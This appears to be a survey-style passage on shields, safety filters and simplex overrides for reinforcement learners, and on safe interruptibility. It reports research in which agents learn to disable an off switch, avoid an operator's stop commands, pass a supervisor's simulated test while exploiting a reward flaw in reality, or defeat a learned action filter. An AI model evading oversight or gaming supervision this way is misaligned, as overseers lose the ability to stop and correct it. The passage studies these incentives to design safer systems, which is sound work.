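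An action mask also changes the learning rule. Many algorithms estimate a state's value from the best action available in it. Krasowski and colleagues explain that with a mask, the algorithm must use the best permitted action instead. Otherwise, it would base the state's value on an action that the mask will block.

#### Why an unsafe proposal can be optimal

Suppose action $a$ is unsafe and the shield always replaces it with $a'$. Whether the agent proposes $a$ or $a'$, the shield executes $a'$, and the next state and the reward have the same probabilities. Without a penalty, the two proposals therefore have the same long-term value $Q$:

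$$Q(s,a) = Q(s,a').$$

If $a'$ is the best safe action, then $a$ is tied for best, and a policy that always proposes $a$ is optimal. In the water tank at 95 litres with the valve closed, for example, the agent has no reason to prefer "closed" to "open," because the valve stays closed either way. The agent gains nothing from the override, since it could have proposed $a'$ itself, but it also has no reason to learn which actions are unsafe.

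A penalty $c$ for unsafe proposals breaks the tie, because it makes $Q(s,a) = Q(s,a') - c$. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, since learning can end before the policy is optimal. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training, with or without a penalty.

#### When the actions are continuous

Safety filters for continuous actions have a related problem, which Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call action aliasing. A filter that picks the closest safe action maps many unsafe proposals to the same action. At 60 metres from the wall and 20 m/s, the barrier-function filter from the earlier example doesn't let the car accelerate. Proposals of 0.5 m/s² and 2 m/s² both become zero and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't indicate that 0.5 m/s² is closer to safe.

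The effect on training depends on where the designers put the filter. If they treat it as part of the environment, the agent's critic, a network that estimates how good each action is, has to learn from experience that all proposals the filter turns into the same action are equally good. They can instead make the filter the last layer of the policy and calculate the training update through it. In the car example, the filter outputs $\min(u,0)$ for a proposal $u$. The slope of this function is zero wherever $u$ is positive, so the update is zero for those proposals.

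Markgraf and colleagues prove that both set-ups have the same optimal values under mild assumptions, but find that aliasing is more harmful when the filter is part of the policy. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the distance between the proposed and executed actions. A proposal of 2 then receives four times the penalty of a proposal of 0.5, which gives the agent a direction in which to improve.

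When the filter is built into the policy, the training algorithm has exact information about how the executed action, after any override, responds to a small change in the proposed action, and it uses this to adjust the network's weights. This doesn't imply that the trained network represents the filter or plans around it.

### Neural Simplex: retraining after a switch

In early simplex designs, an unrecoverable command disabled the learning component until someone re-enabled it by hand. Nothing in the architecture corrected the component, so it could make the same mistake again. Phan and colleagues addressed both problems in 2019 with the Neural Simplex Architecture, which retrains the network while the fallback controller is in control and then returns control to the network.

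During this time the network runs in "shadow mode", in which it continues to propose actions but the system doesn't execute them. A separate module simulates one step of the plant with each proposal and stores the proposal, the simulated next state and a reward. A proposal that would have triggered a switch gets a large negative reward, which was −20,000 in the rover experiment, compared with +10,000 for reaching the target. The fallback controller's own actions never enter the training data, because training on them would teach the network to imitate the fallback and might make it perform worse.

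The network therefore gets information about overrides only through training. Its input is the state of the plant and doesn't include which controller is in command. The simulated next states show where the network's own action would have led, not what the fallback controller did. The retraining doesn't affect the simplex proof, which covers every command any version of the network could send.

Phan and colleagues used two rules for returning command to the network. Under the first, the decision module simulates the network and the plant together for a number of steps, and returns command if no switch would occur. The override mechanism therefore predicts the learning component, rather than the reverse. A wrong prediction leads to another switch, not an accident. The second rule is a form of hysteresis. With the rover's settings, the fallback controller takes over about 0.41 metres from the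 nearest obstacle at the top speed of 0.8 m/s, and the network gets command back when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away.

The researchers tested the method in three simulations, including one in which a rover had to reach a target in a field of 12 round obstacles. The fallback controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 updates of the network. The researchers then ran the network without any fallback from 1,000 starting points. After retraining, the number of runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so some of the improvement may be specific to that field.

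The second simulation modeled an artificial pancreas, which controls a diabetic patient's blood sugar by pumping insulin. Its fallback controller turns the pump off, because no controller can remove insulin already delivered. The researchers deliberately stopped the network's initial training early. The fallback controller took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In 1,000 test runs without a fallback, the original network reached an unrecoverable state every time and the retrained one never did.

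For the third, an inverted pendulum, they compared two ways of training a network from scratch. One replaced each unrecoverable proposal with the fallback controller's action and trained the network on the replacement. The other penalised the proposal and ended the run safely. In 1,000 test runs, networks trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, after about 15 steps on average, while networks trained with the penalty completed all their runs of 500 steps. The penalty may not explain all of the difference, because the methods also differed in whether a training run continued after an override.

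### Synergistic Simplex: information in both directions

In *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Lui Sha, 2026), the learned and the verified parts of a self-driving car exchange information while it drives.

#### From the safety layer to the network

If a proposed action fails the safety check, the safety layer first sends the learning component the constraint that the action violated, such as the position of an obstacle that the network missed, and requests a new proposal. If the new proposal passes the same check, the car executes it. Otherwise, the car executes the fallback action.

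Of the designs described here, this one is the closest to being designed so that the learning component plans around the override. The component receives the reason for the rejection and can look for another way to reach its goal. The safety proof considers the three actions the car could execute: the first and second proposals, which must each pass the check, and the fallback action, which is assumed to be safe. Since the check covers every possible command, knowing the constraint doesn't help the component get an unsafe action through. The theorem doesn't limit how long the second attempt may take, so a real car would also need a deadline.

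Bansal and colleagues tested this link in nuPlan, a driving simulator, with an obstacle in the car's lane that the learned part had missed. In 29 of 39 runs, the planner changed lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop, and the car completed its route. They give no results for the same planner without the link, so the figure doesn't show how much the link contributed.

#### From the network to the safety layer

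The second link lets the safety layer use information from the network, a practice that certification standards normally prohibit. An earlier version of the architecture had a verified obstacle detector that braked for obstacles the network had missed. It could not determine which lane an obstacle was in, so it also braked for some obstacles in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex gives the detector the network's estimate of where the lanes are.

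Bansal and colleagues decide which outputs the safety layer may use by drawing a graph of how faults can spread between functions. An output is acceptable if no path in the graph connects its source with the network's obstacle detection, in either direction. Lane detection meets this condition, but a processing stage that feeds the obstacle detection does not, because a fault there could cause errors in both the network and the safety layer that is supposed to catch the network's errors.

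They tested this link in another simulator, CARLA, on roads without traffic. When the missed obstacle was in the next lane, the earlier architecture completed 1 of 10 runs and the new one 7 of 10, with no collisions. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed every time under the network alone, and both architectures stopped it. To imitate a missed obstacle, the researchers replayed commands recorded on an empty road, so the network had no chance to react to the safety layer.

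The link increases the risk when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a faulty lane estimate causes a failure directly, $f_2$ the probability that a missed obstacle does so when nothing catches it, and $f_3$ the probability that the faulty lane estimate misleads the safety layer. The probability of failure is $f_1$ in the earlier architecture and

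$$f_1 + f_2 f_3 (1-f_1)$$

in the new one. If $f_1$ is 0.2 and the other two are 0.5, the link raises the probability from 20% to 40%. Bansal and colleagues note that neither architecture guarantees safety in such a double failure. But their condition allows the two functions to share inputs, so a fault in something that both rely on could cause them to fail together.

The link also weakens the statement "for every command," which now holds only while the lane estimates are correct. Those estimates come from the component that the safety layer is meant to check. A network that placed an obstacle in the wrong lane could make the safety layer ease off the throttle when it should brake. Bansal and colleagues treat this as an accidental fault and argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. A component that planned around the safety layer could use the lane estimates to influence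 the check.

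## Does the learner come to lean on the override, or to avoid it?

A learning component that trains under a switch, a shield or a filter can adapt to it in two ways. It can become dependent, behaving properly only while the override is there to correct it. It can also learn to avoid overrides, either by proposing different actions or by staying away from the places where overrides happen. The same agent can avoid the overrides that reduce its reward and rely on the others.

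### Taking the shield away

An agent behind an action mask can't choose an unsafe action, so it never learns what such an action would do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when the mask is removed. It used six grid tasks in which the agent could not observe its exact state, such as crossing a maze of traps or reaching a door ahead of a faster robot. The agents trained for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, an on-policy algorithm.

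In two of the set-ups, the shield was active for the first 1,000 episodes. The researchers then either switched it off at once or faded it out by gradually lowering the probability of applying it from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of safety violations, averaged over the six tasks. An episode can contain at most one violation.

| Training | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
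|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |

After the shield was suddenly switched off, the agent broke the safety rule in almost half of the remaining 4,000 episodes. It had learned little about which actions to avoid. But it still earned more than an agent that had never had a shield, because it had already found the rare rewards in these tasks while shielded.

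Fading the shield worked much better. When the shield sometimes lets an unsafe action through, the agent receives the bad reward and can learn from it, while most of its episodes still go well. The shield was still blocking many unsafe actions as it faded, which partly explains why there were only 27 violations during training. The five afterwards are better evidence that the agent itself had learned. However, designers can use this method only where an occasional violation is tolerable, and the guarantee disappears along with the shield. Carr and colleagues suggest fading for shields that are stricter than necessary.

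### Dependence in 880 agents

In a larger 2022 study, Hamilton and colleagues looked for dependence on the override. They trained 880 agents in 88 set-ups, with ten random seeds for each. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions under a speed limit that tightened as the craft approached its target. Some agents learned with PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm, and others with SAC, an off-policy one. The researchers then tested the trained agents with the override on and with it off.

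Agents sometimes came to depend on the override. On the pendulum, PPO agents that recorded their own proposed actions succeeded in every test, with or without the override. In two-dimensional docking, with a simplex override that simulated the fallback controller at run time, agents trained without a penalty for overrides succeeded in 92% of tests with the override and 34% without it. A penalty narrowed the gap to 73% with the override and 46% without it. In three-dimensional docking, agents trained with the penalty did about equally well with the override (89%) and without it (92%). Even within one set-up, whether agents became dependent varied with the random seed.

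Success rates can also fail to show that an agent depends on the override. In another version of the two-dimensional task, the override used a safe set computed in advance. Agents trained without a penalty succeeded in 85% of tests with this override and 83% without it, but without it they broke the safety rules on about 155 of the 230 steps in an average test. Agents trained with the penalty broke them on about 1 step in 565. This fits the earlier argument that an unpenalised agent has no reason to prefer a safe proposal to an unsafe one that the override will replace anyway.

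The action that agents recorded for learning also affected how much they relied on the override. On the pendulum, PPO agents that recorded the executed action instead of their own proposal needed the override on about 28 of 200 steps to keep the pole within its limits. Without the override, the pole left those limits after 65 steps on average. SAC agents that recorded the executed action needed almost no overrides and scored the same with and without them. This comparison is based mainly on the pendulum, because SAC rarely docked the spacecraft.

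Hamilton and colleagues suspect that overrides near the edge of the safe set kept the PPO agents from exploring enough. Another likely reason is that PPO is on-policy, so it needs data from its own policy. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) require on-policy learners to store the proposed action, but let off-policy learners store either that action or the one that replaced it.

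### How large the penalty has to be

The 2022 study did not settle how the size of the penalty affects dependence. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested different penalty sizes on a simulated quadcopter that had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds. The filter kept the quadcopter inside a space 5% smaller than the figure, so following the path exactly would have broken the limits. The agents learned with PPO and stored their proposed actions. The penalty was a weight $\alpha$ times the squared distance between the proposed and the executed action.

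| Training | Score with filter (maximum 250) | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The controller that scored best with its filter, at $\alpha = 1$, could barely follow the path without it. Raising $\alpha$ to 10 lowered the score with the filter by only 3.4 points and eliminated the difference between the average scores with and without it. But the scores without the filter varied far more from run to run. The score also measures only how closely the drone follows the path. Every kind of controller in the study broke the limits without the filter, although larger penalties made this less frequent.

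Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues see no problem with dependence as long as the filter stays in place. The safety proof supports their view because it holds for any controller. But Hobbs and colleagues wanted engineers to have some confidence in the primary controller as well, and a drone that scores 31 out of 250 without the filter gives them little. If the filter's software stops running, a dependent controller is likely to fail at the same moment.

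Training with the filter did help while the filter was on. The controllers moved less jerkily because they no longer pushed against a limit that the filter enforced. On a real quadcopter, the best of them scored 316 out of 375. A controller trained without the filter scored 264, and one trained without the filter but with a penalty for breaking the limits scored 312, so most of that gain didn't require training with the filter.

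### Learning to cooperate with a filter

These experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and in the last two the agent had no opponent. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (September 2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues trained four-legged robots to play a touchdown game against each other. Each robot tries to reach the other's end of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

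Wu and colleagues first trained a safety filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. They then added the filter to the simulator and trained the playing policies there with a version of PPO. The policies received no model of the filter and no penalty for overrides, but they experienced what happened when the filter changed their actions. The researchers say the policies learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing tactics that avoid unnecessary overrides.

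In a simulated tournament, the policies trained inside the filter won 76.5% of their games. The best of the policies trained by four other methods, without a filter, won 56%. Adding the same filter to those four after training raised the share of games without a safety violation by up to 22 percentage points, but it raised no win rate by more than 7.4 points. In a second version of the game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter after training lowered the win rate of the strongest of the four from 68% to 46%. The policies trained inside the filter won 77.5% of their games in that version.

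Together with the drone results, this shows that a controller can do badly when a filter it trained with is removed or when one it trained without is added. Wu and colleagues attribute the poor results after adding a filter to repeated unsafe proposals, which the filter kept correcting in ways that hurt play. That is plausible, but they report win and safety rates, not how often the filter intervened. They also never ran their own policies without the filter, so their experiments don't show how much those policies depend on it.

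Some dependence on the filter would not be surprising. The researchers saw feints and sudden stop-and-turn moves appear earlier in training with the filter, which they attribute to the filter braking or steadying the robot whenever it got into danger. A policy could learn to avoid the overrides that lose games and still rely on the ones that keep the robot upright, since nothing in its reward would discourage that reliance.

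Their theorem covers a perfect filter, which blocks every unsafe action and changes no safe one. If both players use such filters and neither can gain by changing its policy, then neither could gain by switching to any other safe policy without a filter. The filter therefore does not disadvantage them against an opponent that also plays safely. The filter in the experiments was learned and imperfect, and its policies still broke a safety rule in 10% of the tournament games.

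The team also tested the robot against a human, with ten rounds in each role. As attacker, it reached the line in seven rounds and avoided violations in eight. The best of the other methods reached the line in five and avoided violations in six. That is a small difference over ten rounds. The other robots also played without a filter, so the test can't separate the effect of training with a filter from the effect of using one during play.

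### When the override is a stop command

So far, the learner has avoided overrides by avoiding danger. But a person can also override a robot by telling it to stop, and the robot can learn to avoid being told.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a direct route or a detour. The direct route pays 10, but an operator stops the robot on half of those trips, and a stopped trip pays 0. The detour always pays 6, and nobody stops the robot there. If the robot values the direct route by what it actually earns on it, it gets

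$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0 = 5,$$

and takes the detour. If it doesn't charge the interruptions to its own choice, it values the direct route at 10 and keeps taking it.

The example scales up one from Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Their warehouse robot gets a reward of 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors, because carrying is more important. But it rains half the time, and then a human has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The human's interventions changed what it learned even though its reward function was correct.

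Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents that learn neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which researches risks from advanced AI, placed this work within research on corrigibility in *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016).

#### The definition

The approach is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, and not as an event in its environment. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy and $\pi_{\text{int}}$ the policy it has to follow when interrupted, such as standing still. After the history $h$, the agent executes action $a$ with probability

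$$\theta_t I(h)\,\pi_{\text{int}}(a\mid h) + \bigl(1-\theta_t I(h)\bigr)\,\pi(a\mid h).$$

The function $I(h)$, which takes values between 0 and 1, determines when an interruption should begin, for example when an operator sends a signal. The number $\theta_t$ limits the probability that the interruption then takes effect.

Now let $h_t$ be a history that the agent has produced with all its interruptions. Let $V^{\pi}(h_t)$ be the value of following $\pi$ from there if nobody ever interrupts again, and $V^{*}(h_t)$ the highest value any policy could reach. The policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for every $I$ and every $\pi_{\text{int}}$, there is a sequence $\theta_t$ approaching 1 such that, with probability 1,

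$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\bigl(V^{*}(h_t)-V^{\pi}(h_t)\bigr)=0.$$

A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time goes to zero. In both versions, the agent has to end up acting as if it would never be interrupted again, no matter how many times it has been interrupted before.

A policy that is optimal for the task without interruptions meets this definition trivially, but one that is optimal given the interruptions may not. Orseau and Armstrong show this with an agent that can earn 0.9 per step in one place, or 1 per step by moving to a place where someone may interrupt it. With a discount factor of 0.5 and no interruptions, staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2. Once interruptions succeed at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so the agent stays where it is and nobody can interrupt it again. The value of its policy without interruptions therefore remains 0.2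 below the optimum.

#### What Q-learning needs

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a standard off-policy algorithm, is safely interruptible in a finite MDP with bounded rewards where every state is reachable from every other. They also assume that the size of the learning steps shrinks at a suitable rate, and that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions. In the limit, the agent must become greedy, choosing the action it rates highest.

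The last condition is the reason for $\theta_t$. If an interruption always worked, the agent might never learn what happens past the point where the operator stops it. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions is $\theta_t = 1-c/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of visits to the state and $c$ is a constant of at most 1. With $c = 1$, a stop command fails one time in ten in a state the agent has visited 100 times, and one time in a hundred after 10,000 visits.

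A strict shield can't meet this condition, because it is meant to block every unsafe action, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. If Q-learning records executed actions, it never updates its estimate for an action that the shield always blocks. Whether the agent keeps proposing that action then depends on the estimate it started with.

Sarsa, an on-policy relative of Q-learning, is not safely interruptible, but a simple change makes it so. Orseau and Armstrong also prove that even an ideal agent, too powerful to run on any real computer, can be safely interruptible in deterministic environments. They intend this as a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent agent must resist being shut down.

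### Which learners count the override

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend these results to other overrides and other learners. Their modified-action MDP is an ordinary MDP with one more part, a function

$$P_A(a\mid \pi, s),$$

which gives the probability that the system executes action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. In an ordinary MDP this is just $\pi(a\mid s)$. Shields, filters, stop commands and damaged motors all fit the model. Because $P_A$ can depend on the whole policy, so does a supervisor who tests how the agent would behave elsewhere before letting it act. *Discovering Agents* (2022) redraws the model's diagram to make clear that the agent sees the state when it decides, but not the result of the modification.

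Q-learning and two versions of Sarsa all keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the value of each action in each state. After executing $a$ in $s$, receiving the reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, each moves $Q(s,a)$ towards a target:

- Q-learning uses $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, the value of the best next action.
- "Virtual Sarsa" uses $r+\gamma Q(s',a')$, with $a'$ drawn from the agent's own policy.
- "Empirical Sarsa" uses the same formula, with $a'$ the next action that the system actually executes.

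Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the best policy for the unmodified MDP if the system executes every action in every state infinitely often. Virtual Sarsa must also become greedy in the limit. Both then act as if the override did not exist. Empirical Sarsa takes later overrides into account but ignores one that affects the action it is choosing now. It may also have no stable solution.

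A fourth kind of learner, policy search, keeps no such estimates. It tries variations of a policy and keeps those that earn more reward. Because it compares only total rewards, it takes every override into account, whenever it occurs.

Whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy doesn't predict these results. Virtual Sarsa and the other two are all on-policy, but only Virtual Sarsa ignores overrides, as off-policy Q-learning does.

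#### The two routes again

Whether a learner takes the detour depends on these rules, on when the operator steps in, and on which action is recorded. The operator may replace the choice of the direct route with "stop", or may let the robot set out and replace "continue" with "stop" halfway. The table gives each learner's undiscounted value for the direct route alongside the detour's value of 6.

| Learner | Executed action recorded, stopped at the start | Executed action recorded, stopped halfway | Proposed action recorded |
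|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 10, direct | 10, direct | 5, detour |
| Virtual Sarsa | 10, direct | 10, direct | 5, detour |
| Empirical Sarsa | 10, direct | 5, detour | 5, detour |
| Policy search | 5, detour | 5, detour | 5, detour |

When the record contains the executed actions, an interrupted trip counts as evidence about "stop". The trips recorded as "direct" or "continue" were all completed, and each earned a reward of 10. Empirical Sarsa gives a different result when the operator intervenes halfway through the trip, because it values setting out by the action that comes next, which is "stop" half the time.

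If the record lists the action the robot proposed, the stopped trips count against that action. The interruption then becomes part of the environment, and even Q-learning values the direct route at 5. Q-learning therefore ignores interruptions only if the record lists the executed action instead. Policy search doesn't use these records, so changing them doesn't affect it.

Ignoring the interruptions has a price. The robot that keeps going direct earns 5 per trip on average, when it could have earned 6.

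#### Off switches and a supervised test

Langlois and Everitt tested all four learners. In one grid task, a supervisor could stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. Policy search and Empirical Sarsa learned to disable the switch, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not.

The ranking of the learners reversed in the second task. The agent could drink whisky on its way, which gave a small reward but made many of its later actions random. Here it is sensible for the agent to take the modification into account. Policy search and Empirical Sarsa avoided the whisky, and the two learners that had left the off switch alone drank it.

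In the third task, the agent chose between doing a job in simulation and doing it in reality, and one time in ten it ended up in the other place. Either way, it could do the job honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. The reward for honest work was 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw raised these to 1 and 3. Whenever the agent entered reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor ended the real job, with a penalty of 3.

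| Learner | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Policy search | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the game's rules. An agent that chose reality and worked honestly everywhere would earn 1.8. Each learner reached the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Policy search earned the most by behaving well in the test and badly outside it. Langlois and Everitt prefer the learners that earned the least, because an agent that the supervisor keeps catching makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

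Langlois and Everitt distinguish two kinds of incentive. An agent has an adversarial state incentive if it gains by steering towards states where the override constrains it less, for example by hiding or by disabling a switch. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it gains by shaping its own actions or policy to avoid triggering the override. Policy search has both incentives, Empirical Sarsa has only the first, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have neither. Langlois and Everitt also cite an earlier experiment by William Saunders and others, in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned action filter.

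### Avoiding danger and avoiding the operator

A learner that takes the override into account when optimising its reward learns to avoid overrides that reduce its reward. Designers of shields and filters want this. The drone flew more smoothly and the robot played better because training had taken the filter's corrections into account. PPO with proposed actions in its records, the usual choice in this work, also takes the override into account.

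The same training would also count an operator's stop command as an override, because the reward reflects only that an override was penalized, not whether it prevented a crash or carried out a person's decision. This is an inference from the theory, since none of the experiments with filters included a stop command.

Penalties sharpen the conflict because they are the standard remedy for dependence. Suppose the reward for the direct route is 14 instead of 10. With half the trips stopped, the average reward is 7, which beats the detour's 6, so the robot goes direct even if it counts every interruption. Then the designer adds a penalty of 4 for each override, to teach the robot not to rely on its shield, and the penalty also applies to the operator's stops. The direct route's average reward falls to $7 - \tfrac{1}{2}\times 4 = 5$, and the robot takes the detour.

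A designer could treat the two kinds of override differently, recording the proposed action when a shield prevents a collision and the executed action when an operator says stop. Langlois and Everitt note that a learner could both leave the off switch alone and avoid the whisky if the designer made this choice for each intervention, but they did not test such a mixture. Mixing the records this way would work only for overrides that depend on what the agent proposes in its current state, not on the rest of its policy. It also needs a learner such as Q-learning, because PPO performs badly when its records contain executed actions.

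The designer would also have to know which kind of override each one was. Some are both kinds at once, as when an operator presses stop because the robot is about to hit someone. If that stop is recorded as a consequence of the robot's choice, the robot learns to avoid both the danger and the operator; otherwise it learns to avoid neither.

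## What must hold outside the learner for the guarantee to stand?

The safety proofs for simplex architectures and shields depend on five assumptions about what is outside the learning component. If one of these is false, an accident can happen even when every component works as designed.

### The model has to cover the real environment

A decision module or a shield uses a model to predict the effects of an action, so it protects only against dangers the model includes. Koenighofer and colleagues warn that if the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it.

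In the earlier braking example, the car could brake at 5 m/s², so the fallback controller took over 42.8 metres from the wall. On a wet road the same car may brake at only 3 m/s². If it starts braking from 20 m/s at that distance, it hits the wall at about 12 m/s.

Engineers can guard against this by assuming the lowest deceleration they consider possible. With 3 m/s², the threshold rises to 70 metres. The car is then safe on wet roads, though it might still hit the wall on ice, and on dry roads it brakes 27 metres earlier than it needs to.

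They can also check the model while the machine runs, by comparing each prediction with the sensor readings that follow. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that use learned models to predict the effects of actions, describes an experiment in which such discrepancies revealed unexpected forces on a real quadcopter. It cautions that detection and recovery are separate. A correct alarm can still come after the machine has passed the last state from which its backup plan would have worked. This could easily happen to the car. While it cruises at constant speed, its measurements reveal little about how well it can brake, so the model may seem accurate until the fallback controller needs the brakes.

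When an override replaces the learner's proposed action, the monitor has to compare the outcome with the prediction for the executed action. If it used the proposed action instead, the override could look like a fault in the model. For example, if an override braked a car when the learner had proposed accelerating, a system that updated its model from such records might learn that accelerating slows the car down.

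### The specification has to include every harm that matters

Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked industrial control systems, could damage motors by driving them outside their safe range. In *S3A*, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) describe the worm setting a motor's frequency, normally 807 to 1,210 hertz, to 1,410 hertz, then 2, then 1,604, and repeating the sequence. They acknowledge that a simplex architecture would have let these commands through unless its decision module was monitoring for them. A limit on temperature or pressure, for example, might not have caught them in time.

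Wang and colleagues point out that even when the specification includes a harm, a limit on average harm can permit a few severe violations. If a vehicle may cause one unit of damage per trip on average, it may cause 1,000 units on one trip in a thousand. A one-unit limit on each trip would forbid that.

Engineers can look for omissions by testing the system and studying past accidents. Zheng and colleagues suggest that language models could help by extracting requirements from a system's documents and pointing out missing assumptions, if someone checks their suggestions independently. None of these methods can show that the list of harms is complete.

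A monitor can also check for abnormal behaviour without information about what harm that behaviour might cause. Mohan and colleagues built a system that times the main control program, which normally takes 4.8 to 5.4 microseconds per run, and switches to the fallback controller if a run falls outside a slightly wider range. On an inverted pendulum, this check could detect an intrusion within 5.7 microseconds. A decision module that monitored only the pendulum needed 100 milliseconds to detect an attack in which the researchers took control and sent the motor its maximum voltage.

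The timing check works because the control program is short and regular. The check can reveal that someone has altered the software, but it would be much less useful against a badly trained network, because a network of fixed size takes about as long to calculate a harmful command as a harmless one.

### A safe action has to exist

Koenighofer and colleagues note that no shield can be computed where no safe action exists, and that the practical solution is to lower the safety requirements if possible. Suppose a car's model allows a pedestrian to step out from behind any parked van, 2 metres ahead of the car. Even if it starts braking immediately, the car can stop in time only if it never passes a van faster than 16 km/h. If the model also allows the pedestrian to run into a stationary car, no action can rule out a collision. The engineers would then have to weaken the rule, perhaps by forbidding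 only collisions that happen while the car is moving.

Many fallback controllers bring the machine to a stop, but some tasks can't be stopped safely. An aeroplane can circle only until its fuel runs out. In the artificial-pancreas experiment, the fallback turned off the insulin pump. This prevents dangerously low blood sugar, but a patient whose body makes no insulin can't go without it for long.

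Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009), in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, applied their design to a cardiac pacemaker, where switching the device off could kill the patient. They aimed for "fail-operational" guarantees, meaning that the system keeps doing its essential job after a fault. Such a fallback controller must do more than stop the machine, which makes it harder to verify.

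Sometimes the decision module can act before a safe stop becomes impossible. A car shouldn't stop on a level crossing, so it should enter only if it is certain to reach the other side. The algorithm that computes a shield finds such rules by working backwards, as it did for the rule that keeps the water tank's valve from opening above 93 litres.

If the machine leaves the winning region anyway, Koenighofer and colleagues suggest using a predefined action, such as braking or landing, or allowing only the safest action available. Neither option restores the guarantee, although Wang and colleagues point out that recovery may still be possible after the machine leaves a verified region.

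### The monitor has to see the true state

Suppose the car's only distance sensor reads 10 metres too high. The learning component drives on because the wall seems far away. The decision module uses the same reading, so it switches to the fallback controller at a true distance of 32.8 metres instead of 42.8. The car brakes as hard as it can but still hits the wall at about 8.5 m/s.

This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats both a component and its safeguard. Running the safeguard on a separate computer doesn't prevent it. In Mohan and colleagues' prototype, the decision module and fallback controller run on their own chip, but they get their sensor readings from the same interface as the main controller.

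The fault can also come from outside the machine. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, objects placed near a parked vehicle changed how driving software predicted that vehicle would move. The researchers collected real sensor data and found changes in the planned path, but did not test whether a car would crash. In another study, attackers who knew how a system estimated its state learned to generate false measurements that made the estimate worse but differed too little from the expected values to be detected. A monitor that checks the model against the sensors can therefore miss an attack on the sensors.

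#### What independent sensing can do

The usual remedy is to give the monitor its own sensors, preferably of a different kind. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 times. If their failures were independent, both would miss it once in a million times. But if dense fog blinds both of them once in 10,000 times, they fail together about 100 times as often. Using a second camera instead of the scanner would help even less, because more conditions would affect both sensors.

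Designers can also check different sensors against each other. For example, a robot's camera images and wheel rotations should give matching estimates of how far it has travelled. Wang and colleagues recommend such checks, and also testing whether the readings were taken at the same time. They want designers to report false alarms as well as missed faults, since a strict check can discard accurate readings of rare hazards.

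Zheng and colleagues propose that perception software should report "unknown" instead of a guess when its operating conditions no longer hold, so that a decision module can plan for the worst case. This works only if the software can detect that something is wrong. Shields for partial observability have a similar limit. They can track several possible positions when sensor readings are vague, but they can rule out the right position if a sensor confidently reports the wrong one.

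Independence can also be lost in the software. Wang and colleagues note that some newer systems use one model both to choose actions and to predict their results. Because the two functions share data and internal representations, they can fail together. If such a model fails to detect an obstacle, it may choose a path through it and predict that the path is clear. Synergistic Simplex deliberately gives up some independence by letting the safety layer use the network's lane estimates to avoid needless braking.

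### The learning component can act only through its commands

According to Mohan and colleagues, early simplex designs ran both controllers and the decision module as ordinary application software. The plant's safety therefore also depended on the operating system. A faulty controller that crashed the operating system could also disable the fallback controller.

#### Separate hardware

The system-level simplex architecture, which Bak and colleagues introduced in 2009, puts the decision module and the fallback controller on separate hardware, an FPGA (a chip with configurable circuits). The learning component stays on the ordinary processor. The design covers faults in that processor, its operating system and the controller running on it. Bak and colleagues deliberately introduced controller and operating-system faults while the system was balancing an inverted pendulum, and report that it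 withstood them.

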